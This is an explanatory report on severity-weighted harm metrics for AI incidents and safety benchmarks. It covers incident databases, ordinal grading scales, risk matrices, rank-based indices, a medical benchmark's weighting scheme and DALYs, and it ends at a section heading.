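# Severity-weighted harm metrics for AI safety evaluation and incident reporting

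## What a severity-weighted harm metric is

A severity-weighted harm metric counts harmful events and multiplies each one by a number for how bad it is, so that people can compare or add different kinds of harm. Trauma medicine and computer security have long had severity scales. They are less common in AI safety, where developers mostly publish pass rates on tests and the editors of public incident databases mostly publish lists. A weighted metric is meant to help people decide which failure to fix first, or which one a regulator needs to know about.

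The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that draws largely on press reports, gives each event a single ID number. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists the 148 IDs added between May and July 2026. Incident 1503 concerns a name-reading system, reportedly an AI, that skipped and misannounced graduates at a community college ceremony in Arizona. Incident 1528 concerns a surgical navigation system that allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke during a sinus operation. Each adds one to a plain count of incidents, though hardly anyone would call them equally bad. Incident 1585 also adds one, although it covers more than 8,000 people whom Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned by mistake. A plain count therefore doesn't measure how many people an event harmed or how badly.

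### The terms

Harm is a loss or injury that has happened to a person, group or institution. A hazard is a condition or event that could lead to harm but has not yet done so. For example, a surgical display that shows an instrument a few millimetres from its true position is a hazard, and an artery torn as a result is a harm. Severity is how bad a harm is for those who suffer it, regardless of how often it occurs. Likelihood is the probability that it occurs. Exposure is how much people use the system, measured for example in operations, conversations or miles. Expected harm is the probability of each outcome times its severity, summed over all outcomes. A mitigation is a measure meant to make harm less frequent, such as an alarm that stops the surgeon in time, or less severe, such as a blood supply in the next room.

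Organisations distinguish harm from hazard in different ways. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, reserves "AI incident" for events that led to actual harm and classifies near misses under "AI hazard". The AI Incident Database's editors also include "near harm" events, such as self-driving Uber cars that ran red lights, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, includes the potential for harm in its definition of "AI harm", then has analysts mark whether the harm occurred or only may occur. Two teams could therefore report different totals for the same month without either making a mistake.

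### The general form

Most severity-weighted metrics are versions of one sum:

H = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₖwₖ

Here nᵢ is the number of harms of kind i, and wᵢ is the severity weight for that kind. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Arizona system botched 40 names, that a botched name has weight 1, and that a disabling stroke has weight 5,000. Then H is 40 × 1 + 1 × 5,000, or 5,040. If every weight is 1 and every database entry counts once, H is the plain count, which here is 2. The plain count is therefore a weighted metric with equal weights, and anyone who prefers it still needs to justify those weights.

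The arithmetic is simple, but the choices that come before it are hard, starting with what to count. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm wrongly accused families of fraud. An editor can enter this as one event or as a separate incident for each family, and it is hard to say when the harm began or ended. Some harms have no countable victims. A recommendation system may affect a whole society while no individual can point to an injury. Paeth and colleagues index such cases but call them perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare.

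The analyst must also decide what exposure to count over, since forty harms in a thousand uses is a far higher rate than forty in a billion. The sum needs a unit, which might be deaths, money, points on a scale, or years of healthy life, as in the DALY and QALY of health economics. It also needs weights and a source for them. Instead of a single plain sum, an analyst could report the worst outcome alone, keep a separate total for each group of victims, or count one disaster as worse than the same losses spread over many small accidents. An analyst who uses a plain sum with fixed, positive weights is making the strong assumption that enough botched names outweigh a stroke.

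### Estimating harm and recording it

People use severity weights in both evaluation and incident reporting. Evaluation estimates harm before or during deployment from how a system behaves in tests. Nobody has yet counted the harms, so the n in the formula has to come from probabilities. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) calculates expected harm by multiplying the failure rate on a benchmark (a standard test set) by how common the relevant situation is in real use and by severity.

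Yu and colleagues use copyright as their worked example. In a benchmark called HarmBench, attempts to make GPT-4 Turbo violate copyright succeeded about 0.6% of the time. Yu and colleagues estimate that about 1% of real queries follow such attack patterns, that about 0.2% of infringements end in litigation, and that a medium-sized platform handles some 3.6 million queries a year. Average damages are about $31,591. Multiplying these figures gives expected damages of roughly $14,000 a year, which they report only as an order of magnitude, $10,000. Replacing the average damages with their high-severity figure of $2.9 million raises the estimate about ninetyfold, even though the model's behavior is unchanged. Yu and colleagues stress that these figures are rough guesses, but the example shows how heavily a risk estimate can depend on severity, which the benchmark does not measure.

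Incident reporting deals with harm that has already happened, and officials have to decide which incidents to escalate. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 criteria for describing an incident. Seven are mandatory, and the OECD lists the severity of the impact among them. Severity serves here more as a threshold than as a multiplier. It helps determine whether an event requires a report or an investigation, and legal definitions of a serious incident set the threshold at different levels. For that purpose, it may be enough to know that a stroke is worse than a misread name, but an evaluator also has to know how much worse it is to add the two harms or trade one against the other.

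### Why a list of incidents does not measure risk

It is tempting to take the incident databases, attach weights and call the total a measure of AI risk. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain why this fails. A raw count mixes at least three things, which one can write as a product:

recorded harms = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share of harms that reach the record

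If the number of reported incidents doubles, we can't tell from the count alone whether the systems became more dangerous, people used them twice as much, or journalists took more interest.

In their main case, Mengesha and colleagues counted US conversations in which a user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. The AI Incident Database held two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, a sixfold rise. They then estimated the number of conversations from usage data and OpenAI's published figures, including its statement that about 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They estimated that harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations in which users sought such support rose from 4 million to 12 million. Total harm therefore rose by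 a factor of about 1.7, while the rate per conversation fell from 60% to about 33%.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching database entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Bad responses per relevant conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The estimates depend heavily on OpenAI's data, since Mengesha and colleagues had to apply its rates to every chatbot. Their uncertainty model gives 59% to the reading that exposure grew while harm per use fell, 10% to the reading that both grew, and leaves the rest unclassifiable. Severity weights are also hard to apply, because a chatbot that fails to discourage a suicidal user has created a hazard, but in most of these millions of conversations nobody knows whether an injury followed. Counting the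 harms inside each database entry doesn't help much either. That count rises from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, and almost all of the increase comes from two entries that each summarise many cases, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about its users.

The share of harms that get recorded is no steadier than exposure. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures, lists as its first limitation that media-based databases miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how public attention to AI first inflates the AI Incident Database's count, and how the routine use of AI later lowers it because single failures stop being news. What the editors search for also affects the count. The May to July batch has a cluster of incidents from Kosovo because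 Atherton went looking for them, and Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred.

Legally requiring companies to report incidents only partly helps. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named companies to tell the US road-safety regulator about certain crashes that involve automated driving. They don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so a company with more crashes may just have driven more miles. NHTSA also cautions that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than others because it learns about more of them. IIHS, the American insurers' road-safety institute, asked NHTSA in 2026 to require standardised mileage figures. For AI systems in general, *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) identifies deploying organisations' audit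 data as the most direct source of denominators for incident rates.

Severity weights cannot correct these problems and may make them worse. According to Mengesha and colleagues, news-based databases over-represent acute, dramatic events and under-represent slow and diffuse ones. If the dramatic events also carry large weights, the weighted total will overstate their share of all harm, because many lesser harms are missing from the sum. The databases still provide a lower bound on the true number of harms and preserve details of how things went wrong. They can also support comparisons over time if their biases stay roughly constant, but the drifts just described make that doubtful.

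### How safety benchmarks treat severity

Few AI safety benchmarks measure severity, even though the analyst controls the test. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 of them, or 79%, report a proportion of passes and failures as their main or only result, such as how often outputs were biased or attacks succeeded. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity. Of these, 14 give a principled justification for the levels, based on earlier research, industry standards or AI usage policies. The other 22 rely on the designers' own judgement or on labels from a language model, or state no reason for their levels.

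The sample is broad but not exhaustive. Yu and colleagues searched the main machine-learning, language-processing and fairness venues for English-language papers, counted privacy and fairness tests as "safety", and coded papers in batches until new batches showed no new patterns. They ask readers to treat the exact counts as "indicative trends". About one in fifteen benchmarks has justified severity levels, which is a small minority even with a generous margin for error.

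Pass-or-fail scoring is adequate for ranking models when a benchmark covers one narrow kind of harm at one level of severity, because a severity weight would multiply every model's score by the same number. It becomes a problem when designers pool unlike harms. HarmBench reports one attack success rate across very different categories of request, so a model that fails on the gravest ones can tie with a model that fails on the mildest. Test scores can also be a poor guide to the harm people experience. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of whether AI systems meet ethical principles and found that most of them assess the model or its output. Many had no clear connection to the place where people experience harm. A toxicity score is evidence of a hazard, but as Yu and colleagues point out, halving the score need not halve the harm.

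### Whether to have a single number

One reason to use a single number is that people make these trade-offs anyway. Suppose a developer has enough engineers for only one of two projects. One would prevent 200 wrongful account bans a month and the other would prevent one serious injury. If the developer chooses to prevent the bans, and its aim is to prevent as much harm as possible, the choice implies that a serious injury is less than 200 times as bad as a wrongful ban. If the developer writes down the weight, a colleague or a regulator can object that the figure is absurd, and others can hold the developer to it next year. Mengesha and colleagues similarly argue that their structured questions force analysts to state choices that would otherwise stay "buried in unstated assumptions".

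The argument against a severity-weighted total is that it hides the choice of weights again. The figure of 5,040 in the example above doesn't show that a stroke was set at 5,000, and people will quote the total. The total also doesn't show who bears the harm, because a plain sum stays the same if every injury moves from one group of people to another. This problem is acute in the copyright estimate, which measures the platform's liability, so an author whose work the model copies but who never sues adds nothing to it. Yu and colleagues want benchmark designers to state whose values lie behind a judgement of harm, and they treat systematic disagreement between demographic groups over the same scenario as information, which an average discards.

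An analyst can publish the weights and the separate counts next to the total. This helps most if outsiders can check where the weights came from, but they would have very little to check for the 22 benchmarks with unjustified severity levels.

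## From severity grades to numbers

A severity-weighted total needs a number for each harm, but people who assess incidents mostly record severity as a grade, such as "minor", "moderate" or "severe". Turning the grades into numbers requires information that the grades don't contain.

### Ordinal and cardinal scales

An ordinal scale puts grades in order, but the distances between them are unknown. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they show that the winner beat the runner-up, but not by how much. On a cardinal scale, differences or ratios between values have meaning. Ten kilograms is twice five kilograms, and the gap between 10 and 15 degrees Celsius equals the gap between 15 and 20. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) applies S. S. Stevens's classification of scales, under which adding or multiplying ordinal grades is undefined. Giving a stroke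 a weight of 5,000 and a botched name a weight of 1 means treating the stroke as 5,000 times as severe, which requires a cardinal scale on which ratios have meaning.

Suppose chatbot A caused three moderate incidents, while chatbot B caused two mild incidents and one severe one. The table compares their average severity under two sets of numerical labels.

| Labels for mild, moderate, severe | Average for A | Average for B | Worse on average |
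|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1.67 | A |
| 1, 10, 100 | 10 | 34 | B |

Both sets of labels keep the grades in the right order, so we can't choose between them from the grades alone. Chatbot B comes out worse whenever the step from moderate to severe is more than twice the step from mild to moderate. Whether it is that large depends on the harms themselves, and an analyst who averages 1, 2 and 3 assumes without noticing that the two steps are equal.

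Comparing arithmetic means is meaningless on an ordinal scale, according to *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale* (2009), which builds on work by Orlov. Medical researchers have the same problem when they score patients' outcomes. *Bounding Causal Effects for Ordinal Outcomes Under Positive Dependence* (2026) warns that a treatment effect can look substantial under one set of scores and disappear under another. Many researchers average grades anyway, and *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) describes a nearly century-old dispute over the practice.

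Part of the dispute can be settled case by case, because some comparisons hold under any relabelling. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) shows that no relabelling can reverse a regression result on survey answers if the result has the same sign at every cut-off of the scale. The same test works for averages. All of A's incidents are moderate or worse, against a third of B's, so A looks worse at that cut-off. At the next cut-off B looks worse, because a third of its incidents are severe and none of A's are. Since the direction changes between cut-offs, which average is worse depends on the labels. If all of B's incidents were severe, B would be worse under every set of labels that respects the order.

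### What goes wrong in risk matrices

The most common tool that does arithmetic on grades, or something close to it, is the risk matrix. This is a table with grades of likelihood along one side and grades of severity along the other, and each cell gives a risk rating such as "low" or "high". Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, identified four faults:

- A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%, partly because it gives very different risks the same rating.
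- It can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.
- Its categories are too coarse to guide spending on countermeasures.
- Its inputs need subjective judgement, so two users can give the same risks opposite ratings.

Krisper retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency grade, but the small leak would be rated a medium risk because its severity is negligible, while the large one would be rated high. Over a week, the small leak spills 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the large one.

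Ratings can even be worse than random when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones grave. In Cox's demonstration, frequency and severity add up to a constant. If that constant is 0.75 and the matrix splits each 0-to-1 scale at 0.5, a hazard with a frequency and severity of 0.375 gets two low grades and a "low" rating, although the product of the two is about 0.14. A hazard with a severity of 0.70 and a frequency of 0.05 gets a "medium" rating, although its product is only 0.035. AI harms may well follow this pattern, since disasters have so far been much rarer than small errors.

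Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's criticism on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), the condition Cox's argument requires, and the "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risk. However, none of the infections had reversed ratings, and a reversal appeared only when they generated extra data points from a fitted curve. They advise using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them. The risk values they checked the matrix against also depended on judgement, because they set the severity of each infection at a power of ten, from 10 to 100,000.

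AI developers have adopted similar scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's formula, which multiplies likelihood, severity and observability into a score from 1 to 64. The evaluators gave the company's framework 0% for a precisely defined method because it doesn't explain how to assign the component scores. Krisper objects to the same kind of multiplication in engineering, where making a fault easier to detect can sharply cut its score without changing the hazard. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), the likelihood grades are better defined because each covers a tenfold range of odds. The method then combines them with severity grades to produce another grade, a risk level from 0 to 9.

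### The severity grades in use for AI incidents

CSET, the Georgetown policy centre, developed an early severity scale for the AI Incident Database, which still includes it in the *CSETv0* taxonomy. "Negligible" meant a minor inconvenience that was easy to remedy. "Moderate" meant that people were injured but not killed, or that financial, political or other interests were materially affected. "Severe" covered a small number of deaths or grave injuries, and "critical", the top grade, covered many deaths or serious disruption at a national or global scale. Two annotators classified each of 100 incidents, grading 46 as negligible, 19 as minor, 12 as moderate and 6 as severe, and marking 16 as unclear.

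Every grade above negligible also included events that nearly caused that level of harm, so the scale mixed harms with hazards. A near miss that could have killed someone got the same grade as a death. The grades also don't quite match the annotators' other answers, which recorded deaths in eight incidents, while the grade counts allow for at most seven incidents in the top two grades. CSET's later framework, *Adding structure to AI Harm*, lists severity among its future features.

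The current scale comes from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which covers about 1,600 incidents from the same database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten of the categories derive from CSET's work, and the tracker's team added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to what people can know) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. A language model grades each incident in every category, using press and other reports. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so an incident in which a chatbot defames someone is graded negligible for environmental harm.

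The levels are wide. MIT FutureTech, a research group, published full definitions for the original ten categories when it surveyed experts with a closely related scale. In MIT FutureTech's version, physical harm and financial loss have these levels:

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
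| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or an existential threat | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

Adding these levels gives absurd results. Three minor financial losses add up to 6 and one catastrophic loss scores 5, although the three minor losses total at most $3 million and the catastrophic one is at least $100 billion. An analyst can fix this for financial losses by going back to the dollar amounts, but discrimination and privacy have no such underlying unit. The levels also aren't comparable across categories. Mylius (2025), who introduced the tracker's tool in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, explicitly doesn't claim that a given level is equally bad in two categories. A level 3 privacy breach may be worse than a level 3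 physical harm or much less bad, and the scale doesn't show which.

### Whether raters agree

Grades are of little use if two careful people give the same incident different ones. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a weighted kappa of 0.31 between two experts who independently graded ten incidents in ten categories of harm. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A value of 0.31 conventionally counts as only "fair". The sample is tiny, and kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree if nearly all ratings fall in one grade, which is likely here because few incidents cause many types of harm. So 0.31 may understate how well the experts agreed, but it is weak evidence that the scale, which policymakers use to follow trends, is reliable.

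Several language models matched the experts' agreed grades at least as well as the experts had matched each other. Automated grading is therefore about as reliable as a single expert, which is a low bar in this case. In early spot checks on the tracker's original 0-to-10 scale, Mylius found that the tool's grade differed from a human's by one or two points in roughly 20% of incidents. A June update to the AI Incident Tracker (2025) replaced that scale with a 1-to-5 scale and clearer definitions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's current overview, *How is AI harming us?*, still calls the patterns in the data indicative and notes that no systematic validation study is complete.

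Work on AI test sets suggests that raters disagree more about how strictly to grade harms than about how to rank them. The raters in *DisaBench* (2026), a benchmark for harms to disabled people, agreed only moderately on severity levels (0.43 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Their median harmfulness ratings ranged from 2 for the most lenient rater to 4 for the strictest. Yet they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which used a four-point scale on deliberately borderline prompts, raters who disagreed were typically one grade apart.

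The effect of a one-grade disagreement depends on the weights. Moving an incident from moderate to severe raises its score by 50% if the grades are weighted 1, 2 and 3, but multiplies it by ten if they are weighted 1, 10 and 100. With the second set of weights, a single disputed incident can dominate the total. When raters agree on the order of incidents but not on their grades, that is a reason to use methods that rely only on the order.

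### Using the order alone

The most developed method of this kind for AI harms comes from Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*. Their index, AIH, gives each category of harm a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score is meant to signal a more urgent category. The calculation has five steps:

1. Put the M severity grades in order and number them from 1, the least severe, to M.
2. Find the share of the category's records that falls in each grade.
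3. Add up the shares from the bottom, to get the share of records at or below each grade.
4. For each grade k, plot a point with that cumulative share as its horizontal position and k/M as its vertical position. Start from the origin and join the points with straight lines.
5. Measure the area under the line. This is the AIH.

For chatbot B above, the shares are 2/3, 0 and 1/3. The line runs from the origin to (0.67, 0.33), up to (0.67, 0.67) and on to (1, 1). The area under it is 0.39, compared with 0.50 for chatbot A, which has everything in the middle grade. A therefore ranks as worse under AIH, as it did with the labels 1, 2 and 3.

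The match is no coincidence. Each grade contributes a strip whose width is its share and whose average height is (k − ½)/M, so the whole area simplifies to

AIH = (average rank − ½) / M

Vei and colleagues show that AIH is a linear function of the Criticality Index, an average-rank measure from cyber security. They present AIH as free of assumptions about the distance between grades, but averaging ranks implicitly treats every step between grades as equally large. AIH uses only the ranks of the labels, so changing the top label from 9 to 10 has no effect. For the same reason, labelling the grades 1, 10 and 100 would still put B ahead of A.

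Vei and colleagues also tried the index on 816 annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, another public repository. The annotations had no severity grades, so the researchers ranked the groups of people harmed instead, from artists and content creators at the bottom to government and the general public at the top. Political and economic harm scored highest at 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harm at 0.73 each and financial harm at 0.51. These scores reflect who was harmed more than how badly, so a category that mostly affects the public will score high even if each harm is slight.

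They call the order illustrative and invite users to supply their own. When they swapped neighbouring groups at random, up to five times, the ranking of categories hardly changed (rank correlations of at least 0.97). When they allowed any order, the scores for political and economic harm and for physical harm could each fall anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86. Small disagreements about the order therefore have little effect on the ranking, but someone with a very different view of whose harm is worst would get a very different list.

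### A ranking that turns upside down

A follow-up, *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026), used the MIT tracker's severity grades for 1,498 incidents in the ten original categories. Each incident has three grades per category, for direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the model inferred from the report. Giudici and colleagues computed AIH for each of the three separately, then combined them in a multidimensional Gini index, an extension of the measure economists use for income inequality. The last column of the table gives their "relative distance" version of this index. The average grades follow from the formula above.

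| Harm category | Direct AIH (rank of 10) | Average direct grade | Multidimensional Gini (rank of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 (1) | 1.65 | 0.359 (10) |
| Civil rights | 0.316 (2) | 1.40 | 0.370 (9) |
| Financial | 0.306 (4) | 1.34 | 0.391 (6) |
| Physical | 0.273 (7) | 1.14 | 0.438 (4) |
| Environmental | 0.250 (10) | 1.00 | 0.461 (1) |

Malicious content, which ranked first, and environmental harm, which ranked last, swap places. A second, volume-based version of the Gini index ranks all ten categories in the exact reverse of their direct AIH order.

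The basic reason for the difference is that the Gini index is high when most incidents are at one severity level, whichever level that is. Applied to income, the index is high when a few people hold most of the money. Here the five severity levels take the place of people, and the incident counts take the place of money. A category in which all 1,498 incidents were catastrophic would get the same score as one in which all were negligible. Giudici and colleagues attribute the difference to AIH treating the three kinds of grade separately while the Gini index treats them jointly, but that can't be the main reason, because environmental harm has the lowest AIH on all three.

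Environmental harm is very close to the extreme where every grade is negligible. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, an earlier version of the tracker's dashboard, showed only one incident with a direct environmental grade above negligible. If all the direct, indirect and inferred grades in a category were the same, the index would be about 0.462, and environmental harm scores 0.461. It ranks first because hardly any recorded incident harmed the environment.

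Giudici and colleagues caution that higher values "do not by themselves indicate greater absolute severity", more frequent harm or more people affected, and they advise also looking at AIH and the incident details. They still suggest that the index could help set priorities by identifying categories that deserve closer attention. That suggestion is hard to accept, because the index gives the same value to the mildest possible record and the worst.

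The AIH column also needs careful reading, because the index mixes how often a type of harm occurs with how bad it is when it does. Physical harm ranks only seventh because most incidents injured nobody. Comparing categories also assumes that a given grade is equally bad in each, which Mylius declined to claim.

A safer way to use order alone is to publish the number of incidents at or above each grade. If one system has a higher rate at every cut-off, it is worse under any weights that increase with severity. When the cut-offs rank the systems differently, as when one causes many moderate harms and the other a few grave ones, someone has to assign numerical weights to decide which is worse.

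### Assigning numbers: the NOHARM benchmark

There are infinitely many ways to map grades to numbers, as *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (2022) points out, so whoever picks one has to argue for it. An unusually well-documented example comes from medicine. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. The benchmark has 1,100 tasks, made up of 100 cases and ten variants of each that change details that shouldn't affect the advice. For each case the team listed actions a doctor might take, 4,249 in all, and three physicians rated each action, which gave 12,747 ratings.

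The ratings run from 1 to 9. The doctor should take actions rated 7 or more, and leaving one out is a harm of omission. The doctor should avoid actions rated 3 or less, and recommending one is a harm of commission. Severity increases with distance from the middle of the scale, so harms are severe for actions rated 1 or 9, moderate for 2 or 8, and mild for 3 or 7. Because no patient received the advice, these are hazards in this report's terms, and Wu and colleagues write of "potential" for harm.

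Depending on the model, the advice had potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Hypothetical advice that recommended nothing would have had that potential in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the models' severe errors were omissions, which a test that only looked for dangerous advice would have missed. The 37% figure is also a baseline for judging the models. A model with potential for severe harm in 10% of cases seems alarming if the comparison is zero, but it does much better than no advice, although few patients would really face that alternative.

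Wu and colleagues then combined the grades into a single score, with weights of 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. The score balances precision, the weighted share of a model's recommendations that are appropriate, against recall, the weighted share of the appropriate actions that it recommends. To see how much the weights matter, suppose a patient needs one action whose omission would be severe, two whose omission would be moderate and four whose omission would be mild. Model X misses only the severe one, and model Y misses only the four mild ones.

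| Weights for mild, moderate, severe | Recall of X | Recall of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 86% | 43% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 73% | 64% |
| 1, 8, 24 | 45% | 91% |

Equal weights and the plain labels 1, 2 and 3 both favour the model that missed the critical action. With 1:8:24, the order reverses.

To choose the weights, Wu and colleagues ranked all the models under each scheme in a grid of possible schemes. They then used Kendall's tau to compare each ranking with those from neighbouring schemes. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.95 means that two rankings of 20 models disagree on about five of the 190 pairs. The scheme 1:8:24 had the lowest weights that reached a tau of 0.95.

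A stable ranking does not show that one severe harm is as bad as 24 mild ones. Stability depends on which models were tested and how their errors are distributed. If the better models make fewer errors of every grade, almost any weights will give the same ranking, so the ranking cannot show which weights are right. Very steep weights also produce stable rankings. With 1:1,000:1,000,000, severe errors would decide nearly every comparison, and adjusting the weights slightly would change little. An evenly spaced grid also favors large weights, because moving from 24 to 25 is a much smaller proportional change than moving from 2 to 3. Choosing the lowest weights that pass is a sensible stopping rule, but a threshold of 0.90 or 0.98 could have produced a different ratio with no change in what happens to patients.

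There are still good reasons for the choice. Wu and colleagues wanted to rank models, so it matters more that the ranking survives small changes in the weights than that the ratio is exactly right. They published the weights and the procedure, so others can recompute the scores with their own weights. They also report the rate of severe errors separately, and readers can use that rate without accepting any ratio. Taking the lowest stable weights limits the influence of the severe grade, which they describe as "inherently noisy".

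To reduce noise, the benchmark counted a harm as severe only if all three raters called it severe, and otherwise moved it down to moderate. This keeps a single overcautious rater from making a harm count as severe, but it also biases the published rates of severe harm downward. Agreement was high by the benchmark's own standard, with 95.5% of the ratings of appropriate and inappropriate actions falling within a three-point range. But ratings of 7, 8 and 9 fall within that range even though they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm, which have weights of 1, 8 and 24.

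The ratio becomes a problem when someone uses the score to trade one harm for another. Suppose a hospital can adjust its system in a way that prevents one severe omission but causes 20 extra mild ones. The adjustment would improve the score, because one severe omission counts as much as 24 mild ones, but neither patients nor doctors ever judged whether that exchange is worth making. Justifying it would require people's judgements about the harms themselves. Health economists obtain disability weights this way, by asking people to compare states of health.

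## Disability-adjusted life years

The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, measures deaths and injuries in the same unit, years of healthy life lost. It dates from the first Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study, which the World Bank commissioned in 1992 for a report on which health programmes countries should fund. Christopher Murray of Harvard and Alan Lopez of the World Health Organization (WHO) ran the study with a network of more than 100 scientists, according to *History of global burden of disease assessment at the World Health Organization*. Murray explained the DALY's technical basis in a 1994 article, and researchers have revised the study and the measure several times since.

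### The formula

The DALY has two parts:

DALY = YLL + YLD

YLL = deaths × remaining life expectancy at the age of death

YLD = new cases × disability weight × duration in years

YLL stands for years of life lost to early death, and YLD for years lived with disability. "Disability" means any loss of health, including a week of flu. The disability weight is a number from 0, for full health, to 1, for a state as bad as death. A year with a condition weighted 0.25 counts as a quarter of a year lost, so four people who each live with it for a year together lose as much as one person who dies a year early. In the general sum H, the severity weight of a death is the person's remaining life expectancy, and the severity weight of an injury is its disability weight times its duration.

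Remaining life expectancy comes from a reference life table, which lists the years a person can still expect to live at each age. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, explain that GBD researchers have used a composite table since the 2010 edition. For each age, it gives the longest remaining life expectancy recorded in any country and uses the same figure for both sexes. A death at 40 therefore counts equally in every country, whereas national tables would give it less weight where people die younger. Economists who evaluate a programme in one country often use local tables instead.

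Years of life lost should be calculated from remaining life expectancy at the age of death. If life expectancy at birth is 85, people who have reached 80 can expect to live well past 85, because they have already survived the risks that killed others earlier. A common mistake is to subtract the age at death from life expectancy at birth, which gives someone who dies at 80 only five lost years and someone who dies at 90 minus five.

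### New cases and existing cases

The formula above is incidence-based. It counts new cases and assigns all their future years of ill health to the year in which they began. Since the 2010 edition, GBD researchers have instead calculated YLD with a prevalence-based method, which multiplies the number of people who have a condition in a given year by its disability weight and leaves out duration. This method is simpler, and it suits a health ministry that wants to know how much ill health its population has now.

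Prevalence-based DALYs don't suit incident reporting. Suppose a surgical robot paralyses a patient, with a disability weight of 0.296. A prevalence-based count adds at most 0.296 DALYs in the year of the accident and the same again every year for the rest of the patient's life. But GBD researchers assign all the years lost through a death to the year of the death, so a fatal accident with 48 years of life remaining adds 48 DALYs at once. An annual incident report on this basis would count the death about 160 times as heavily as the paralysis, and later reports would still be counting the paralysis decades after the accident. Measuring the harm an incident caused requires counting all of its consequences, including future ones, as part of that incident.

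### Where disability weights come from

For the first GBD study, a panel of public health experts assigned weights to six classes of disability. For the 1996 revision, a small group of health professionals set weights for 483 consequences of disease and injury. The group had ten members, according to Von der Lippe, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2020) in *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*.

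The 1996 group used the person trade-off method. In one version, respondents say how many people with a condition would have to gain a year of life to match the benefit of 1,000 healthy people each gaining a year. Someone who answers 2,000 values a year with the condition at half a healthy year, so the disability weight is 1 − 1,000/2,000, or 0.5. The method drew heavy criticism, partly because it involves valuing disabled lives below healthy ones, and GBD researchers replaced it for the 2010 edition.

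Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, asked the public instead. They surveyed 13,902 people in households in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and 16,328 people from 167 countries online. In the main question, respondents compared short, non-medical descriptions of two imaginary people and said which person was healthier. Household respondents each answered 15 of these questions about randomly chosen pairs. Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, added 30,660 people from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, and estimated weights for 235 health states from the combined answers.

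### From choices to a 0-to-1 scale

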